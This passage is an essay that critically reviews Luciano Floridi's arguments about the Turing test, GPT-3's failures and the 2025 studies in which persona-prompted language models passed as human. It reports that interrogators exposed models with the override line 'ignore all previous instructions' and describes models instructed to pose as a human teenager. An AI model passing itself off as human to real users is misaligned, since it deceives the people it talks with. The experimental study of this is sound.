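Brian Rigsby, who built another of the 2014 finalists, largely agreed with Floridi about chatbots. He thought they could only use tricks, and that fooling an experienced human into seeing general intelligence would take an approach nobody had discovered yet. But nobody could learn from a contest between chatbots whether researchers elsewhere were about to discover one. Floridi compared existing smart technologies to climbing a tree to get to the moon, a journey that ends at the top of the tree. That may have been true of Rose,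 but Rose's failure is very little evidence about the rest of AI.

Floridi also misstates Turing's number in the article. He writes that a machine passes if the judge is "unable to tell the difference" 70% of the time, but Turing expected the interrogator to have at most a 70% chance of being right. The size of the error depends on what "unable to tell" means. If it means that the judge names the wrong party, the threshold is far too high, because even a perfect imitation would fool a guessing judge only half the time. If it means that the judge has no idea and guesses, the judge is right in half of those cases. Assuming the judge is always right in the other 30%, the judge is right 65% of the time overall, which is close to Turing's 70%.

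| Version | Judge is right | Judge is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing's forecast | At most 70% | At least 30% |
| Floridi's version, if the judge guesses in 70% of tests | 65% | 35% |
| Floridi's version, if the judge is wrong in 70% of tests | 30% | 70% |
| Machine that nobody can tell from a human | 50% | 50% |

The guessing version comes close to Turing's figure only by accident. Most readers would probably have thought that a machine has to fool the judge 70% of the time, more than twice the error rate Turing predicted.

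### Does Floridi follow his own first lesson?

Floridi calls "Can a machine think?" meaningless until someone fixes a level of abstraction. Yet he treats failures in the contest as evidence against "true AI" without ever fixing a level for that term. In the 2015 essay, he explains the term with film characters such as HAL 9000 and Samantha, the disembodied voice in *Her*.

Part of this is consistent. All his examples can hold a conversation, so he can conclude without a full definition that a program that can't hold one is not true AI. A program that converses well might still lack something else that true AI requires, which fits his view in 2012 that passing the test would matter less than the method.

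His broader claims are harder to defend. In the 2015 essay, Floridi says flatly that machines are not conscious or intelligent, a few sentences after dismissing the question of whether they can think. In the *Financial Times*, he argues that the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz champion Watson are versions of the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine, he says, has no understanding and less intelligence than a mouse. This is nearly the same argument as the AItheists', which he had described and rejected a year earlier.

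This argument also moves to a different level of abstraction, because it relies on knowing the machinery that the imitation game deliberately hides from the judge. Floridi had discussed a similar case in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. A program that learns seems adaptable to someone who sees only how it interacts with its surroundings, but someone who reads its code sees it following rules. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on the level of abstraction. By the same reasoning, "Watson has no understanding" is incomplete until Floridi says whether he is judging by Watson's answers or its code.

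Floridi could have judged understanding by a program's code or by its answers, but in 2016 he used evidence from both without choosing between them. If he is judging by the code, the car question is irrelevant, because a correct answer would also have come from a Turing machine. But a program that could reliably handle such questions would deserve some credit for understanding if he is judging by the answers.

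## Language models and the Turing test, 2020 to 2026

The programs at the Loebner Prize mostly answered from rules that their developers had written by hand. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected users in June 2020, was instead a language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It could continue any passage a user gave it. Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italy tried it out, and their article contains Floridi's clearest account of what a Turing test can and can't prove.

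### Reversible and irreversible questions

*GPT-3* (Floridi and Chiriatti, 2020) opens by comparing Floridi's robotic lawnmower, Ambrogio, with a woman called Alice. If each mows a lawn, nobody can be certain from the grass alone who mowed which, although the two differ in every other way.

The two authors borrow the term "reversible" from computing. An operation is reversible if you can work out its input from its output. NOT is reversible, because an output of 0 means the input was 1. "Exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ, is irreversible, because an output of 1 could have come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0.

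A question is reversible if the answer shows whether a human or a machine gave it. Floridi and Chiriatti class sums, factual questions and yes-or-no questions as irreversible, and say that even a wrong answer reveals nothing about its author. The reversible ones are "semantic questions", which require an understanding of meaning and context and perhaps some experience of the world, such as how many feet fit in a shoe or what sorts of things one can do with a shoe. This distinction essentially restates the 2009 advice to judges in new terms.

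In a footnote, Floridi applies the distinction to Eugene Goostman, the program that "some people" wrongly said had passed the test in 2014. He writes that he was a judge when the program "was tested", and that a BBC journalist asked it irreversible questions such as "do you believe in God?" He adds that even a machine tossing coins would pass that kind of test. He doesn't say when he judged. The 2009 paper had already criticised the question about God after the Reading contest, where Eugene also competed, so the footnote is not good evidence that he judged again in 2014.

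Two critics replied in 2022 that whether a question is irreversible depends on how differently humans and machines answer it, not on the type of question. They borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists use to infer a hidden trait from someone's answers, and treated being human as the trait. The judge's estimate then changes with each answer, as in the handshake example.

On this account, a judge can learn a lot from yes-or-no questions. "Do you believe in God?" is useless for detecting a coin-tossing machine because humans disagree about the answer. But if a judge asks five questions that 95% of people would answer the same way, such as whether an ant is bigger than a house, a human would give all five expected answers about 77% of the time, and the machine only about 3% of the time.

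The critics also argued that factual questions could expose a machine that answered them too well, because a respondent who answers very obscure trivia correctly is probably not human. They expected this to become the better way of identifying future models, unless developers deliberately limited what their models appeared to know.

### The trials of GPT-3

Floridi and Chiriatti were impressed by GPT-3's writing. They gave it the first sentence of Jane Austen's unfinished novel *Sanditon* and four lines of a sonnet by Dante, and it continued both plausibly. They then tested it on mathematics, semantics and ethics, and concluded that it failed all three tests, producing racist remarks in the ethics test.

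In the mathematics test, GPT-3 correctly solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the solution to x + 40000 = 100000. This is hard to reconcile with Floridi and Chiriatti's classification of sums as irreversible, meaning that even a wrong answer does not reveal whether a human or a machine gave it. Hardly anyone who can solve the first equation would make that mistake in the second.

The semantic test was the shoe question. GPT-3 responded with a story in which a boy asks a man how many feet fit in a shoe and the man replies, "Ten." Floridi and Chiriatti considered this response irrelevant, the product of a system with no grasp of meaning.

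Blunt (2021), in *Imitating Imitation*, found a simpler explanation. The prompt ended with a stray quotation mark, and a quotation mark after a question usually appears in a story, so GPT-3 continued the story. Blunt couldn't get access to GPT-3 and used its much weaker predecessor, GPT-2. When Blunt rewrote the prompt as a question followed by "Answer:", GPT-2 answered "One" and credited the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken. The 2022 critics made a similar change with GPT-3 itself, and "one" became its most probable answer.

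Blunt also complained that Floridi and Chiriatti hadn't reported how many times they ran each prompt, what settings they used, what answer they would have accepted or how humans answered. The last two omissions matter most, because a test meant to separate humans from machines needs results from humans, and "one" isn't the only sensible answer, since Blunt's cat can fit all four feet into a shoe.

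These objections to the experiment are strong, but they don't show that GPT-3 could have passed a Turing test. Blunt agreed that GPT-3 would fail as a chatbot because it gave nonsense answers to nonsense questions, such as "three" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit.

The 2022 critics went further and disputed the claim that GPT-3 had no semantic ability. They argued that to predict text well, a model has to learn regularities in what the text is about as well as in its grammar. GPT-3 could translate, complete analogies and write code from plain English descriptions, which is hard to explain if it had learned only syntax. They thought its real weakness was truthfulness, because its training rewarded plausible continuations whether or not they were true.

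### Failing and passing

Floridi and Chiriatti expected that semantic questions might one day stop exposing machines, and their argument did not depend only on GPT-3's failures. In their view, passing the Turing test is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Their example is Ambrogio, a robotic lawnmower, which can leave a lawn exactly as a person, Alice, would without resembling her in any way.

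This means the test can only provide evidence against a machine. Someone who reasons this way can fairly cite machines' failures, but will need other evidence once machines stop failing.

Floridi was still citing chatbot failures in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and got an answer he called "kindly idiotic". "Forget passing the Turing Test," he wrote. He explained that he used the past tense, writing that the answer "was" idiotic, because developers soon fix most such errors. If so, ChatGPT's failure on the Laura question in January 2023 is weak evidence of what language models could ever do.

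The more lasting part of the editorial is its account of what AI is. Sea waves and ChatGPT can both change things, but only ChatGPT can learn to change them differently or better, because its developers trained it partly by rewarding good responses. People had previously met this sort of agency only in animals, other people and the spirits they believed in. Floridi concludes that ChatGPT is a new kind of agent that acts successfully and improves without understanding anything, which he calls agency without intelligence.

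Floridi thinks it is only partly helpful to compare language models, as many do, to "stochastic parrots", which repeat text without understanding it. He notes that the models restructure what they have learned into new text, and compares them to mediocre students who assemble a coherent essay from a dozen references. This comparison is less critical of the models than he seems to intend, because even a mediocre student understands something.

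### Language models pass

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published two years after the editorial, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first convincing passes in a three-party test. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 paid workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. Each interrogator used a split screen to question a human and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. The test did not include control pairs like those used at Reading, so each program always competed against a real person.

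Two of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The minimal instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, including recent news. The "persona" instructions also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, were the baselines. The table shows how often interrogators picked each program as the human, over 1,023 games.

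| Program | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if interrogators did no better than guessing. Both models met this standard when told to adopt a persona, and interrogators picked that version of GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Turing's forecast required only a 30% error rate, and both models exceeded that overall even with minimal instructions.

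ELIZA's results are a useful check on whether interrogators were paying attention. If they weren't, they would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but they picked it in only 23% of its games. Some who chose it thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

Floridi could object that these were poor judges, much as he and his colleagues had complained about the judges at Reading. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either.

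The questions that worked better, however, didn't obviously test semantics. Telling a model to ignore previous instructions exploits the way developers train it to obey. Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they judged a partner to be human because it didn't know something, as the critics had predicted in 2022. The persona instructions accounted for this too, telling the model, "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." Judges could therefore still catch some machines, but often for being too obedient or too knowledgeable, which doesn't show a failure to understand.

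*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), a second study from the same laboratory, found little evidence that ordinary familiarity with AI makes people better judges. It used a simpler test in which each judge questioned one partner, either a human or a program. These judges were right 64% of the time. Fifty other students each read 50 of the transcripts and were right 60% of the time, which was not significantly different. The readers took one version of GPT-4o for a human in 84% of cases, compared with 73% for actual humans. Those who said they knew more about language models did no better, and nobody improved noticeably with practice. GPT-4o was a worse judge than either group.

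Nobody in the study was trained to question a machine, so its results don't refute Floridi's case for trained judges. They do suggest that choosing their own questions does little to help people who don't know what to ask.

### An objection about time

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) objected to earlier claims that language models had passed the Turing test. They pointed out that Turing's rules set no time limit, though his forecast did. They also took his original comparison literally and ran a second game, in which a man pretended to be a woman, to see how often interrogators guessed wrong when no machine was playing.

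In the untimed test that Temtsin and colleagues published in January 2025, before the San Diego result, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. Only 27% correctly identified GPT-4.5 in San Diego, but the time limit was one of several differences between the studies. Temtsin and colleagues used an older model and told it to answer in formal language, while Jones and Bergen's successful persona used slang and very short replies. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the time limit. Running the GPT-4.5 persona without a time limit would answer that.

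Their objection still limits what the passes prove, because a program that passes a five-minute test might fail an hour-long one. Jones and Bergen agree that longer tests could be harder. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the Turing test has many versions, so there is no single test to pass. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have a friendly chat, from "incredulous" experts, who probe for weaknesses. The San Diego interrogators were mostly closer to the credulous judges than to the incredulous experts Floridi has always wanted.

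### Floridi's position since 2025

Floridi now accepts that conversation may not reveal a machine. In a published discussion of whether computers can handle meaning (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025), he said of chatbots' text, "you can't tell the difference". He compared it to clean dishes, which look the same whether a person or a dishwasher washed them. He said we can learn nothing about the source or the process from the result.

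Floridi also used an analogy to explain how he thinks AI works. In it, a person and an AI assemble a million-piece puzzle from opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape. The AI's side of every piece is white, so it fits the pieces together by shape alone. The finished puzzle is the same, but only the person knows what it depicts. Floridi added that the philosopher John Searle's criticism of AI "absolutely" still stands. Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols by their form and has no access to their meaning.

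Floridi's position had not changed by September 2026. Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, summarises it as the view that AI is agency and not intelligence. Floridi's most recent statement is in another interview titled *Luciano Floridi*, dated 10 September 2026 and published by ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. He says that AI systems translate, diagnose, check legal documents and do advanced mathematics "without understanding anything whatsoever". He adds that his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands only as much as his grandmother's coffee pot.

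Floridi calls this a divorce between completing a task and the intelligence a human would need for it, a metaphor he had already used in 2020. He also concludes that a system that understands nothing can't answer for what it does, so moral responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

### What the passes change

The claim that semantic questions expose machines is out of date. GPT-3 could already give a sensible answer to the shoe question with a better prompt, and current models easily answer both that and the Laura question. The San Diego test alone doesn't prove this, since so few interrogators asked such questions. Floridi and Chiriatti had allowed for such progress when they wrote that semantic questions worked "at least until now".

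The results also cast doubt on the claim that a machine must pass the test to be intelligent. GPT-4.5 failed with minimal instructions and passed with the persona. It is hard to believe that it lacked intelligence in the first case but might have had it in the second because it was told to imitate a teenager. Floridi could reply that a machine only needs to pass under some set of instructions. Even then, an intelligent machine might fail because it is bad at impersonating people.

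The results don't refute Floridi's claim that passing the test isn't enough to show intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves call the test a measure of how humanlike a system is, not a direct test of intelligence. But the machines' answers no longer support Floridi's claim that the machines don't understand, so he now has to base it on how they produce those answers.

If no question about meaning separates humans from machines, Floridi needs other evidence that the machines understand nothing. His puzzle isn't evidence of this, because by making the AI's pieces white he assumes that the AI has no access to meaning, which his critics dispute. The dishwasher comparison is also risky. A dishwasher does clean the dishes, though by a different process from a person's, so Floridi needs to explain why understanding can't also come about in more than one way.

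His best answer is that sensible remarks from a language model are much weaker evidence of understanding than the same remarks from a person. When a stranger talks sensibly about shoes, the most likely explanation is that she understands what shoes are. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of human writing so that it will produce similar text, and that training could explain its sensible remarks whether or not it understands them.

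If we can't tell from a machine's answers how it produced them, we shouldn't infer understanding from a pass on the Turing test, but we also can't use the answers as evidence that the machine lacks understanding. Floridi also grants that dogs, dolphins and birds have "some level" of semantics, and reserves for humans the richer kind that makes sense of the world. Even if language models lack the richer kind, he still has to show that they lack the simpler one.

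Rapaport thinks the question of what intelligence really is matters less than whether people treat a system as intelligent. Floridi can't set that question aside as easily, because he bases his argument about responsibility partly on AI's lack of understanding. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Ohio State Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, says he proposes that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. But it also says that they act without any understanding, which already takes a side in the debate.

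There is some evidence about the process, but it doesn't fully support either side. Blunt reports that OpenAI's researchers found GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, although only 2 of the 2,000 problems appeared with an answer in its training text. It can't have copied most of its answers from that text, so it had apparently learned some general way of subtracting. But its accuracy on addition fell from 80.2% with three-digit numbers to about 10% with five-digit numbers, which one wouldn't expect of someone who understood how to add.
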